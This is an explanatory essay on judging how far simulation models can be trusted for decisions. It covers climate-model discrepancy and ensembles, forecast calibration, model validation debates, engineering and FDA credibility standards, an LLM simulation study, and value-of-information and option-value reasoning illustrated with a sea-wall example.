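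In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026; a different Li) add a term for more complicated discrepancies. They report accurate predictions for chip-making mirrors at temperatures far above those in the data, which is encouraging because most methods fail at such extrapolation. But their proof also requires the analyst to fix the average discrepancies beforehand, and success with one kind of mirror doesn't show that setting those averages to zero, the default, would suit a climate model.

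Some engineers avoid the problem by giving up on estimating the true parameter. *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments* (2026), a study of plastic 3D printing, fits the parameters without the discrepancy and then models whatever gap is left. This is reasonable if the printer will run under conditions like those tested. But the fitted parameters may still be as biased as the straight-line estimate of 0.57, so they are a poor basis for predicting how a different printer would behave.

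### Agreement within an ensemble

Comparing several models is not a reliable substitute for knowing the discrepancy. A set of runs that differ in model, parameters or starting conditions is called an ensemble. If 18 of 20 climate models predict a drier summer, that doesn't justify reporting a 90% chance of one, because the models aren't independent random draws from a population centred on reality. Modelling centres copy one another's code, use the same approximations for clouds and tune their models to the same observations.

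Even slight dependence matters. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of ρ, the average of n models is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 24 models and a correlation of only 0.08, this comes to about 8. Pennell and Reichler (2011) estimated in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* that an ensemble of 24 models contained between 7.5 and 9 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind helps little, because at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 12 or 13. The formula also leaves out any error that all the models have in common. The ice-sheet models of 2007 all lacked ice streams, and their agreement was no evidence that ice streams were unimportant.

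The CMIP6 climate models, which modelling centres ran for the IPCC's 2021 report, show why the share of models that give a result shouldn't be read as its probability. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Zelinka and colleagues (2020), in *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, found that it ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C across 27 models and exceeded 4.5°C in 10 of them. Giving each model equal weight would put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C at 37%.

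Instead, the panel combined evidence from cloud physics, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past, and judged that the sensitivity was likely (at least 66% probable) to be between 2.5 and 4°C. It then used this range and the observed warming to constrain its temperature projections. Hausfather and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem*, warned that other researchers were still averaging all the models equally and so overstating future warming.

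In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, Brunner and colleagues (2020) kept all the models but weighted them. A model gets less weight the further it is from past observations and the more it resembles other models. Two identical models each get half the weight one would get alone, so together they count once. For a scenario with very high emissions, the weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 to 3.7°C above the 1995–2014 level. The weighting relies on the assumption that models that matched the past better will also predict the future better, which needs its own argument. It also can't correct an error that every model shares.

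### Can a small structural error ruin the probabilities?

In 2009, the United Kingdom published climate projections, known as UKCP09, that gave probabilities for quantities as specific as the temperature of the warmest day of summer, for squares 25 kilometres wide and as far ahead as the 2080s. The scientists ran one Met Office model with many parameter settings and added a discrepancy term similar to Kennedy and O'Hagan's. They couldn't observe the 2080s, so they estimated the discrepancy from how much their model differed from a dozen models built elsewhere.

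Frigg, Smith and Stainforth argued in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* (2013) that nobody should treat the results as probabilities for real-world decisions. One objection is that if the dozen models all share an error, the differences between them don't measure how far they are from reality.

Their other objection is more general. A well-known problem in forecasting is that small errors in the starting conditions can grow quickly, and forecasters deal with it by running the model from many slightly different starting points. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this doesn't protect against small errors in the equations. They imagine a fish pond whose population, on a scale from 0 to 1, follows

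next population = 4 × population × (1 − population)

in the forecaster's model, while the real pond follows a very slightly different equation. The model's equation doubles a small error at each step on average, so an error of 0.005 can grow to the size of the whole scale within about eight steps. By then, the forecaster's ensemble may assign high probabilities to populations that the real pond almost never has. Frigg and colleagues call this the "hawkmoth effect", and since every climate model has some error in its equations, they think it threatens detailed climate probabilities.

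Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* that we can learn little about climate models from one badly behaved equation. Climate scientists usually project averages over decades and how those averages change as greenhouse gases accumulate, rather than the exact state of the system on a particular day. Such averages can be stable even where individual paths aren't. For example, anyone in Britain can predict that July will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the weather for a date six months ahead.

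*An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2019) points out that existing theorems on structural stability are about whether a small change in the equations alters the overall pattern of a system's possible paths. They don't establish how quickly two probability forecasts move apart, or that most small changes would be harmful. The fish pond example shows that a nearly correct model can give very bad probabilities, but not that such models usually do.

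The replies seem right that small errors needn't ruin a forecast, but they don't show that UKCP09 avoided this problem. Basic physics and several kinds of observation support a projection of average warming over a continent. A probability for the warmest summer day in one square depends much more on the discrepancy estimate, to which the first objection still applies.

### Checking stated probabilities against events

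Forecasters who make the same kind of prediction every day can settle such disputes by checking their past predictions against what happened. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so that, for example, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. (Calibrating a model is different and means adjusting its parameters.) A reliability diagram plots how often the events happened against their stated probabilities. Calibrated probabilities lie on the diagonal. If events given a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time, their point falls below the diagonal.

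A rank histogram checks whether an ensemble is wide enough. A forecaster sorts, say, nine predicted temperatures from lowest to highest, which leaves ten slots for the observed temperature, including one below all the predictions and one above them. If observations are statistically like members of the ensemble, they should fall into each slot about equally often over many forecasts. When the ensemble is too narrow, observations fall too often into the two outer slots.

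Neither check measures whether a forecast is useful. Where it rains on 10% of days, a forecaster who announces a 10% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Scoring rules measure calibration and usefulness together. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 10% or 50% gives 0.25.

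The logarithmic score is stricter for rare disasters. It is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a disaster strikes, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance gets a penalty of 2.3, one who gave it 0.1% gets 6.9, and one who gave it 0% gets an infinite penalty.

All of these checks need many similar cases. Suppose the crew's program predicted a 10% chance of failure in each of 20 earlier leaks, and the door failed in two of them. The prediction matches the record exactly, but if the true rate were 20%, there would still be a 21% chance of two or fewer failures. One-off decisions offer much less evidence. A forecast for the 2080s has only one outcome, which comes decades after people have acted on it. Splitting the forecast into hundreds of map squares doesn't help much, because a model that underestimates summer drying will probably do so in many squares.

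### Stating the chance that the model is irrelevant

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which the model is perfect. They see two ways out. Forecasters who can compare many predictions with new outcomes, as in daily weather forecasting, should use that record. Other forecasters have to rely on expert judgement about the model itself, and Thompson and Smith want them to state how likely the model is to be irrelevant to the question.

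In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also gave its models' range a lower probability than the models did. It rated the 90% range of their projections for end-of-century temperatures as only "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%. If the real temperature would fall outside that range whenever the models were irrelevant, a probability of 66% implies about a 27% chance that they are irrelevant, since 0.73 × 0.9 is about 0.66.

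A rough guess like the 27% is easier to defend than leaving the number out, which amounts to setting it at zero. Still, nobody can check the 27% either, and experts may overrate models they have spent years building.

For the crew, the number could matter more than the next thousand runs. The program gives a 10% failure rate, and sealing the door is the better choice below 30%. If the program has a probability q of being irrelevant, and the crew knows nothing about the door in that case, the overall chance of failure lies between

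0.1 × (1 − q) and 0.1 × (1 − q) + q.

With q at 15%, the range is 8.5% to 23.5%, and the crew should seal the door. Once q exceeds about 22%, the program's result isn't enough to decide, and the choice depends on what the crew assumes about a door that the program doesn't describe. At 30%, for example, the range is 7% to 37%.

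## What does agreement with past observations prove about a prediction?

The crew could lower its estimate of q, the chance that the program is irrelevant, if the program had matched measurements from earlier leaks. How far to lower it depends on how easily a wrong program could have matched them too.

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argued that no amount of agreement with past observations can prove a model of a natural system true. Many of its examples are groundwater models, which people were using to judge whether proposed nuclear waste sites would be safe.

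A correct groundwater model would reproduce the measured water levels, but an incorrect one might too, so a match doesn't prove that the model is correct. In the same way, if someone promises to stay at home whenever it rains, finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining, because they may have another reason to be there.

Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every component is known and correct. A groundwater model requires a value for the rock's permeability at every point, but hydrologists have measurements from only a few boreholes. Drilling enough holes to measure it everywhere could change how water flows through the rock. Modellers therefore fill the gaps with assumptions, and two wrong assumptions can cancel each other out.

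For example, the flow of water through rock is proportional to the rock's permeability multiplied by the slope of the water table. A model with twice the true permeability and half the true slope gives exactly the right flow. If the true permeability, slope and flow are each 1, the model's permeability is 2 and its slope is 0.5. When a wetter climate adds 1 to both slopes, the real flow rises to 2, but the model's rises to 2 × 1.5 = 3.

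Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists went back years later to compare a model's prediction with what happened. The models had fitted past data, but none had predicted the future accurately, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or hadn't anticipated a change in it. Five studies from one field are too few to give a failure rate.

Oreskes and colleagues prefer to speak of "confirmation", which comes in degrees. They object to "verification" and "validation" because both words suggest that someone has established the truth. Engineers who use the words in the narrower senses given earlier don't claim this, but a resident who reads that a waste-site model has passed "validation" may well think they do.

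The logical point can't guide a decision by itself, since it applies equally to the models used to design ordinary bridges. A decision-maker needs to know whether the models that fit the observations would lead to different actions.

### Extrapolating from a cool seal to a hot one

Suppose engineers have measured how fast gas leaks past the door's seal at 20, 30, 40 and 50°C, with a typical error of 0.05 units per reading (all figures are invented). Two formulas fit the readings about equally well:

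- straight line: leak = 1 + 0.02 × (temperature − 20)
- exponential: leak = 1.01 × e^(0.0155 × (temperature − 20))

| Temperature (°C) | Straight line | Exponential | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| 80 | 2.20 | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| 150 | 3.60 | 7.58 | 3.98 |

The door fails if the leak exceeds 5 units, and an accident would heat the seal to 150°C. The straight line predicts that the door would hold at that temperature, while the exponential predicts that it would fail.

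The straight line's error band does not show this. With one reading at each of the four temperatures, the usual calculation gives a 95% interval of about 3.1 to 4.1 at 150°C, well below 5. The interval widens with distance from the data but, as with the straight line fitted to the simple machine, it does not account for error in the formula itself.

The engineers would need about 100 more readings between 20 and 50°C to tell the two formulas apart as clearly as they could with one more reading at 80°C. Even the 80°C reading couldn't rule out the seal softening suddenly at 120°C, which only a hotter test would reveal.

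Conditions can also differ in several ways at once. A seal that has survived ten minutes at 150°C and ten hours at 50°C may still fail after ten hours at 150°C.

### Is the model good enough for this purpose?

Many scientists and philosophers reply to Oreskes and colleagues that a model needn't be true, only adequate for a stated purpose. Wendy Parker, a philosopher and leading defender of this view, notes in *Model Evaluation* (2024) that how people define a model's quality affects whether they must look beyond its match with the real system. If the standard is adequacy, they must also ask who will use the model and how. For example, a very accurate program that takes a week to run is inadequate for a crew that has an hour.

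According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), climate scientists gave some CMIP6 models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

The reply works well for a leak that heats the seal to only 80°C. Although the two formulas can't both be true, both predict a leak far below 5 units at that temperature, so either is adequate for deciding whether to seal the door.

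It helps much less at 150°C. "This formula is adequate for predicting the leak at 150°C" is a claim about conditions that nobody has tested, so the engineers still need the missing evidence. Sometimes indirect evidence is available. For example, scientists who model how radioactive material would spread after a reactor accident can test the model on other materials released elsewhere. They must then argue that the differences in terrain and material don't matter, and that argument will be only as good as their knowledge of the physics.

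The two formulas show that failure of the hot door is a serious possibility, though they can't determine whether it will hold. Showing that possibility may be enough, because it is a good reason to test a seal at 150°C before anyone depends on it.

Oreskes and colleagues had already criticised the word "adequate". Some waste-site modellers called a model adequate if it was good enough to show compliance with federal regulations, which did not establish whether the regulations themselves were adequate. A modeller can also relax the required accuracy until the model passes. Fixing the purpose and the required accuracy before comparing the model with data prevents this, but it does not show that the regulations are adequate.

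### Why tuning data can't test a model

A good fit to the data used for calibration is weak evidence, and in a simple case statisticians can calculate how flattering it is. Suppose a model has the right form and its output depends linearly on k adjustable parameters, which an analyst fits to n readings by least squares. If the measurement errors have variance σ², the average squared misfit is

- σ² × (1 − k/n) on the readings used for tuning
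- σ² × (1 + k/n) on new readings under the same conditions.

A model with 5 parameters fitted to 20 readings has a misfit of 0.75σ² on those readings and 1.25σ² on new ones. With 20 independent parameters, the model would match the original 20 readings exactly, whatever their values.

A common remedy is to tune the model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Oreskes and colleagues object that the model usually does poorly on the test and the modellers then adjust the parameters again, which turns the second part of the data into tuning data too.

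A useless model can match past observations by luck even if nobody adjusts a parameter in response to the test. Suppose a team tries 20 useless versions of a model, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the team may report only a version that passed.

In a blind prediction, modellers commit to an answer before they see the outcome, so they can't adjust the model to fit it. The outcome may already exist, as long as the modellers don't know it. In CASP, a protein-folding contest that began in 1994, teams predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet made public.

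A measurement that matches a model is stronger evidence for the model if the modellers hadn't seen the measurement when they made it, because a bad model is then less likely to match. Suppose a model has an even chance of being adequate, and an adequate model would match the data 90% of the time. If modellers can tune an inadequate model to match 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a match raises the chance of adequacy only from 50% to 53%. If an inadequate model would match only 20% of the time in a blind test, a match raises the chance to 82%.

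The prediction must also be one that rival models would get wrong. The engineers would learn almost nothing about the leak at 150°C from a blind prediction at 45°C, because both formulas would pass that test.

### What engineering standards require

Engineers can't demand every possible test for every model, so two standards tie the amount of evidence to what could go wrong. NASA issued the first, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During Columbia's last flight, engineers had used a model of foam damage far outside its tested range. Under the standard, NASA staff judge how critical a model is by how much it influences the decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. They also rate its credibility on several factors, including verification, validation and the quality of the input data. Analysts must warn the decision-maker if they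 got a result by using the model outside its permitted limits.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the second, V&V 40, in 2018 for medical devices. A hypothetical pump that moves a patient's blood during surgery can illustrate its steps. Fast or turbulent flow in such a pump can destroy red blood cells.

The company first states the question of interest, which is whether the pump damages few enough blood cells to be used for six hours. It then defines the context of use, which specifies what the model will do and what other evidence there will be. Here, a flow simulation will predict the damage at flow rates of 2 to 6 litres per minute, but laboratory tests with blood will cover only 4 to 6.

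The next step is to assess model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. Damaged blood cells can injure a patient's kidneys, so the consequences are serious. At 4 to 6 litres per minute, the laboratory tests would probably reveal a bad prediction, so the model's influence is moderate. At 2 litres per minute, the company has only the model to rely on, so the model's influence is high.

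The company then sets a goal for each of 13 credibility factors, which cover the software, the numerical accuracy, the quality of the comparison with experiments and the relevance of those experiments to the intended use. If the risk is high, it might refine the computation until further refinement changes the predicted damage by less than 2%, and test several pumps instead of one. V&V 40 sets no universal thresholds, so the company must choose and justify its own goals.

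Finally, the company carries out the plan and judges whether the evidence is sufficient. Suppose the predictions are within 10% of the measurements at 4 and 6 litres per minute. Those tests wouldn't show whether blood circulates inside the pump for longer at 2 litres per minute. Refining the computation further wouldn't help, but the company can run a laboratory test at 2 litres per minute or restrict the pump to higher flows.

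This procedure only partly answers Oreskes and colleagues. It requires the company to state how much its tests differ from the intended use, but people still have to judge whether that difference is acceptable, and the company has a stake in that judgment.

### The draft guidance for AI models in drug development

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a similar procedure for AI models in its draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The draft covers models whose output supports a regulatory decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its aim, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), is to establish the credibility of a model's output "for a specific COU [context of use] based on model risk".

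The procedure has seven steps, which the software vendor IntuitionLabs summarises as defining the question, defining the context of use, assessing the risk, planning the evaluation, carrying it out, documenting the results and deciding whether the model is adequate. As in V&V 40, the risk depends on the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. Suppose a company uses an AI model to decide which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that occasionally causes a fatal reaction. If nobody else checks the participants, both influence and consequences are high. If a doctor also examines every participant, the model has less influence and the company needs less evidence that it is adequate.

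Extrapolation is probably harder to justify for a model that has learned from patient records than for the blood pump simulation. The pump simulation contains laws of physics that also hold at 2 litres per minute, but the patient model may have no comparable basis for predictions about patients unlike those in the records.

The document's recommendations wouldn't bind companies even in a final version. At the end of June 2026, the FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. In August, the FDA's medical device centre published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes. Like the draft, the paper assesses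 risk on two scales, how independently the device acts and the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

### Does adding a simulation improve the decision?

Even a simulation that matches reality may add nothing to what the decision-maker already knows. Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), three researchers at PayPal, tested this in *Augur*. The system, also called Augur, simulates how people will react to a new product or policy. Language models read the documents describing the change, create fictional people who discuss it online, and recommend one of five actions, such as shipping, revising or delaying the change.

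The researchers collected 50 real cases, ten for each action, and asked four language models what the organisation in each case ended up doing. Each model answered every case twice with otherwise identical instructions, once from the title of the decision alone and once with the simulated discussion added. Before the test, the researchers decided to count the simulation as helpful if it raised average accuracy by at least 6 percentage points and, for most of the models, corrected more answers than it made wrong.

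| Language model | Title only | With simulation | Answers fixed | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84% | 80% | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 66% | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 56% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48% | 50% | 7 | 6 |

The average gain was 5.5 points, so the researchers reported a null result. One more correct answer out of 200 would have raised the gain to 6 points. Without a rule fixed in advance, the researchers could easily have called this result a success.

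The researchers think the simulation helps most when a model can infer little from the title, as with GPT-5.2. That is plausible, but they noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and the evidence comes mostly from one model. Taken alone, the 15 fixed and 5 broken answers give a p-value of about 0.04, which would not be significant after correcting for testing four models.

The simulated discussion also contains information from the documents, which is missing when the models are given only the title. GPT-5.2 may therefore have done better because of this information rather than the simulated reactions. A third condition, with the documents but no simulation, would have separated the two effects.

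The cases are also real events from the public record, so Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned some of the outcomes in training, even though Khedar and colleagues removed them from the prompts. This could help explain how it got 84% right from titles alone. It had also helped the researchers label the outcomes. In another session under nominally the same conditions, its accuracy with the simulation was 68% instead of 80%, a difference twice the gain the researchers were looking for.

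The correct answers record what each organisation did, which may not have been the best choice. The test therefore measures whether a simulation helps predict decisions, and only indirectly whether it improves them.

Augur did better at anticipating complaints. In 16 cases where the researchers could find the real public reaction, the simulated reaction included 67–90% of the concerns people had raised, depending on which language model judged. A company might reasonably use it to list objections before a launch, though the researchers couldn't measure how many of the simulated concerns were false alarms. The evidence is much weaker for choosing among the five actions. When the researchers ran the whole system from documents to recommendation in three configurations, it was right in 40%, 36% and 14% of cases, while random guessing would average 20%.

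## When is it worth waiting for more results?

Waiting for a simulation to finish is worthwhile if the remaining results could change the decision and the expected saving from that change is larger than the cost of the delay.

A coastal town is deciding whether to build a permanent sea wall that costs 40 units. The flood hazard is either high or low, and the evidence so far makes each equally likely. If the hazard is high, a town without a wall can expect to lose 10 units in the first year and a total of 100 in all later years. If it is low, the town loses nothing. A wall prevents all of these losses. A final simulation, due in a year, has an 80% chance of identifying the hazard correctly in either case.

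The 10 and the 100 are averages over good and bad years. A single year with or without a flood is weak evidence about the hazard, so we assume that the town learns only from the simulation.

Building now costs 40. Never building has an expected cost of 0.5 × (10 + 100) = 55. If those were the only choices, the town should build.

The town can also wait a year and then choose. Its expected loss in that first year is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the simulation then reports a high hazard, the chance that the hazard really is high rises to 80%. Going without a wall would have an expected cost of 80, so the town should build for 40. If the simulation reports a low hazard, there is still a 20% chance that the hazard is high. Going without a wall then has an expected cost of 20, so the town shouldn't build. Each report is equally likely, so waiting has an expected cost of

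5 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 35.

That is 5 less than building now. With a perfect simulation, it would be 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 25.

The average of 35 covers four quite different outcomes.

| True hazard | Simulation reports | Probability | Cost to a town that waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 40% | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| High | Low | 10% | 10 + 100 = 110 |
| Low | High | 10% | 40 |
| Low | Low | 40% | 0 |

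A town that waits has a 10% chance of losing 110 units, while a town that builds now loses at most 40. If a loss of 110 would ruin the town, it should count that loss as more than 110. Waiting is no longer the better choice if the town counts it as 160 or more.

### What a result is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from being able to choose after learning something rather than before. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, writes it as a difference between two averages, which amounts to

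value of information = average payoff when choosing after the result − best average payoff when choosing before it.

If the simulation were ready today, the town would build the wall after a report of high hazard, at a cost of 40, and go without it after a report of low hazard, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 110 = 22. The average is 31, so an immediate result would be worth 40 − 31 = 9. But the result is a year away, and until then the town has no wall, even in the cases where the result will favor building one. This delay costs 4 on average, which reduces the saving to 5.

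In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the decision-maker. Whatever the result, the town can still do what it would have done without it, so choosing the best action for each result can't be worse on average than choosing one action for all of them. This holds only if the information is free, and waiting a year isn't. The town also has to be right about how reliable the simulation is, and the result itself mustn't cause trouble, for example by leading builders to raise their prices.

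Information is worth nothing when no possible result would change the decision. If the simulation were right only 60% of the time, a report of low hazard would leave a 40% chance of high hazard. Going without a wall would then have an expected cost of 40, the same as the wall, so the town might as well build the wall regardless of the report. If the simulation is right with probability *a*, where *a* is at least 60%, the expected cost of waiting is 75 − 50*a*, which is below 40 only if *a* is more than 70%. Between 60% and 70%, the result is useful but not worth a year without a wall.

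Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on the town's initial estimate of the chance of high hazard. With an 80% accurate simulation, the town should wait for the result if its estimate is between about 14% and 59%, and build now if it is higher. If the estimate is lower, the town should neither wait nor build, because even a report of high hazard would leave the chance below the 40% at which a wall pays for itself.

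### Why average values lead to too many irreversible steps

If a town compares only building now with never building, it will correctly calculate that building now saves 15. It will then build without having considered the cheapest plan, which is to wait for more results before deciding.

Two 1974 articles showed that this is a general problem. Arrow and Fisher studied the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will take irreversible steps more often than they should, even if they care only about the average outcome.

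In the sea wall example, ignoring the simulation can only make waiting look worse than it is. Building now costs 40 whether or not a simulation is coming, because the town can't undo the wall, whatever it learns. The simulation lowers the expected cost of leaving the site empty if the town will learn something useful from it, and otherwise doesn't change that cost. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove the same result for any choice between full development and none, assuming people learn as much by leaving the land alone as by developing it.

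Fisher and Hanemann use the example of a wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year and resists several major viruses, so breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25% chance that preserving its habitat would bring any benefit. On their partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefit was $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development. Even so, being able to learn about the plant before deciding was worth $0.328 billion. Developing the land at once would be right only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

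The $0.328 billion depends heavily on assumed probabilities, and few estimates come from real cases. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation. But this uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much to count benefits to the rest of the world. The prospect of learning mattered far more in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. To accept the improvement now instead of waiting a year to learn more, respondents wanted compensation equal to over 75% of their average willingness to pay for it.

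### Quasi-option value and the gain from postponing

The term quasi-option value comes from Arrow and Fisher. It means the value of what people will learn, given that they don't take the irreversible step now, which is a more exact definition than "the gain from waiting to learn". To calculate it for the sea wall, suppose the town waits a year but no simulation arrives. The town loses 5 in the first year and then builds the wall for 40, because going without one would have an expected cost of 50. The total is 45, compared with 35 if the simulation arrives, so the quasi-option value is 10.

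The same 10 is the town's expected regret from building the wall now. Half the time, the simulation will show a low hazard, and the wall will have cost 20 more than going without one. Graham-Tomasi treats this expected regret as a tax on the irreversible step. A town that ignores what it could learn by waiting would compare a cost of 40 for building now with 45 for building next year, and build now. Adding the 10 raises the cost of building now to 50, so the town correctly waits.

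Postponing saves only 5, because waiting costs 35 and building now costs 40, even though the quasi-option value is 10. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value measures this net saving, which is the improvement from being able to act now or later, after learning, compared with having to act now or never. Their work concerns firms, which usually can't recover the money they invest but can often delay investing it (Pindyck, 1990, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*).

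Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how the two measures fit together. He adds a "simple option value", the value of being able to build later even without learning anything.

| Measure | Comparison | Value for the sea wall |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value | Never build (55) against build now (40) | 15 |
| Simple option value | Never build (55) against wait without learning (45) | 10 |
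| Quasi-option value | Wait without learning (45) against wait and learn (35) | 10 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's option value | Build now (40) against wait and learn (35) | 5 |

Under Traeger's rule, the town should postpone if the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value exceeds the net present value. Here the sum is 10 + 10 = 20, which exceeds the net present value of 15 by 5.

Mixing up the two measures can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a year without a wall cost 30 instead of 10 if the hazard were high. The expected cost of waiting would then be 55 without the simulation and 45 with it. The quasi-option value would still be 10, but the town should build now because that would cost only 40. Dixit and Pindyck's option value would be zero. A positive quasi-option value therefore shows only that the town would learn something useful by waiting.

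The OECD also warns against treating quasi-option value as one more benefit of the forest, alongside its timber or wildlife. Quasi-option value comes from comparing plans properly, so an analyst who has already included the plan to wait and learn would count the same gain twice by adding it separately.

### When damage arrives before knowledge

The sea wall calculation assumes that the town can still build after a year. Suppose instead that the wall has to stand on a bank of shingle, which the sea may wash away during that year if the hazard is high. Each percentage point in the chance of losing the bank adds 0.24 to the expected cost of waiting, because the town may learn that it should build when it no longer can. If that chance is above about 21%, the town should build now.

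Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, analyse a similar risk in polluted lakes, where sewage feeds algae and trout decline. If an authority builds a treatment plant and then learns that the lake was in no danger, it can allow the discharge to resume. But if it waits and learns too late that the lake was close to its limit, the trout may take many years to recover after the sewage stops, or may never return because another species has taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann compare the value of later information after each choice. In this example, the information is more useful if the authority has already controlled the pollution, so the prospect of learning favours acting early.

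Waiting may also not be worthwhile if results come slowly, even when it closes off no options. Suppose the 100 units of later damage are spread evenly over ten years, at 10 a year. If the simulation takes two years instead of one, waiting has an expected cost of 39, only 1 unit less than building now. If it takes three years, waiting has an expected cost of 43, and the town should build now. The simulation is equally accurate in all three cases, but the longer it takes, the more damage the town suffers before it can build the wall. If further research can't reduce the uncertainty at all, delay gains nothing, as the OECD notes.

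Traeger gives an example in which waiting delays a benefit. A project costs 1 and will eventually bring in either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Starting now has an expected gain of 1. Waiting one period reveals which it will be, so the decision-maker can invest only in the good case and gain 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. But that gain comes a period later. If a unit gained next period is worth *β* units today, waiting is better only if 1.5*β* is more than 1, which means *β* must exceed two thirds. Delay matters less when the project is less valuable. If the good case brought in 2 instead of 4, starting now would gain nothing on average, and waiting would be better at any positive value of *β*.

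### When the choice is one of degree

The rule that learning favours caution is less reliable when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how high a town builds its wall or how much a country emits. Michael Hanemann warned in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some conclusions from the all-or-nothing case need changing when any level of development is possible.

People who expect to learn can correct their course later, so they may need a smaller safety margin now. Suppose a country emits a gas in each of two periods. Emissions of *e* in one period bring a benefit of *e* − *e*²/2. The gas never leaves the air, and total emissions over both periods do damage of *k* × total²/2, where *k* is either 0 or 6 with equal probability. (These figures are invented too.)

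If the country will learn nothing about *k*, it should emit about 0.14 in each period. If it will learn *k* before the second period, it should emit 0.25 in the first, so the prospect of learning increases its irreversible first-period emissions by three quarters. In the second period, it will then emit 1 if the gas is harmless and nothing if it is harmful.

Irreversibility still encourages some caution. If the country could later remove gas from the air, under the same cost formula, it would emit 0.40 in the first period. Because it can't, it emits only 0.25. But the prospect of correcting its course later raises first-period emissions by more than irreversibility lowers them.

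In 1980, Larry Epstein published a test for whether people facing such a choice should do more or less now if they expect to learn more later. The test is based on how a small increase in today's action changes what people can achieve later, and how that change depends on their beliefs. In the example, at first-period emissions of 0.25, a small increase adds damage at a rate of 0.94 if the country won't learn *k*. If it will, the rate is 0 when the gas is harmless and 1.5 when it is harmful, which averages 0.75. Extra emissions now add less damage on average if the country will learn *k*, so it should emit more now than if it won't.

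Economists disagree about how often this happens. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that learning favours caution more widely than earlier work suggested. Epstein's condition guarantees a result when it holds, but the result can still hold when the condition fails. They say the same of two later conditions that other economists had presented as necessary. They think the real exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. In *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005), they add that the effect fails when people are unwilling to shift consumption between periods. But the emissions example needs only a benefit that levels off and damage that grows faster than the total, which are both common assumptions about pollution. It would therefore be risky to assume that the exceptions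 are rare without checking the case at hand.

### Climate policy has both problems at once

Climate policy involves both irreversibilities mentioned earlier, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and greenhouse gases last a long time. The chance of learning more about the damage is therefore a reason to invest less in cutting emissions now, but also a reason to emit less now. A country can't easily do both. Kolstad (1996) analysed this tension in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*.

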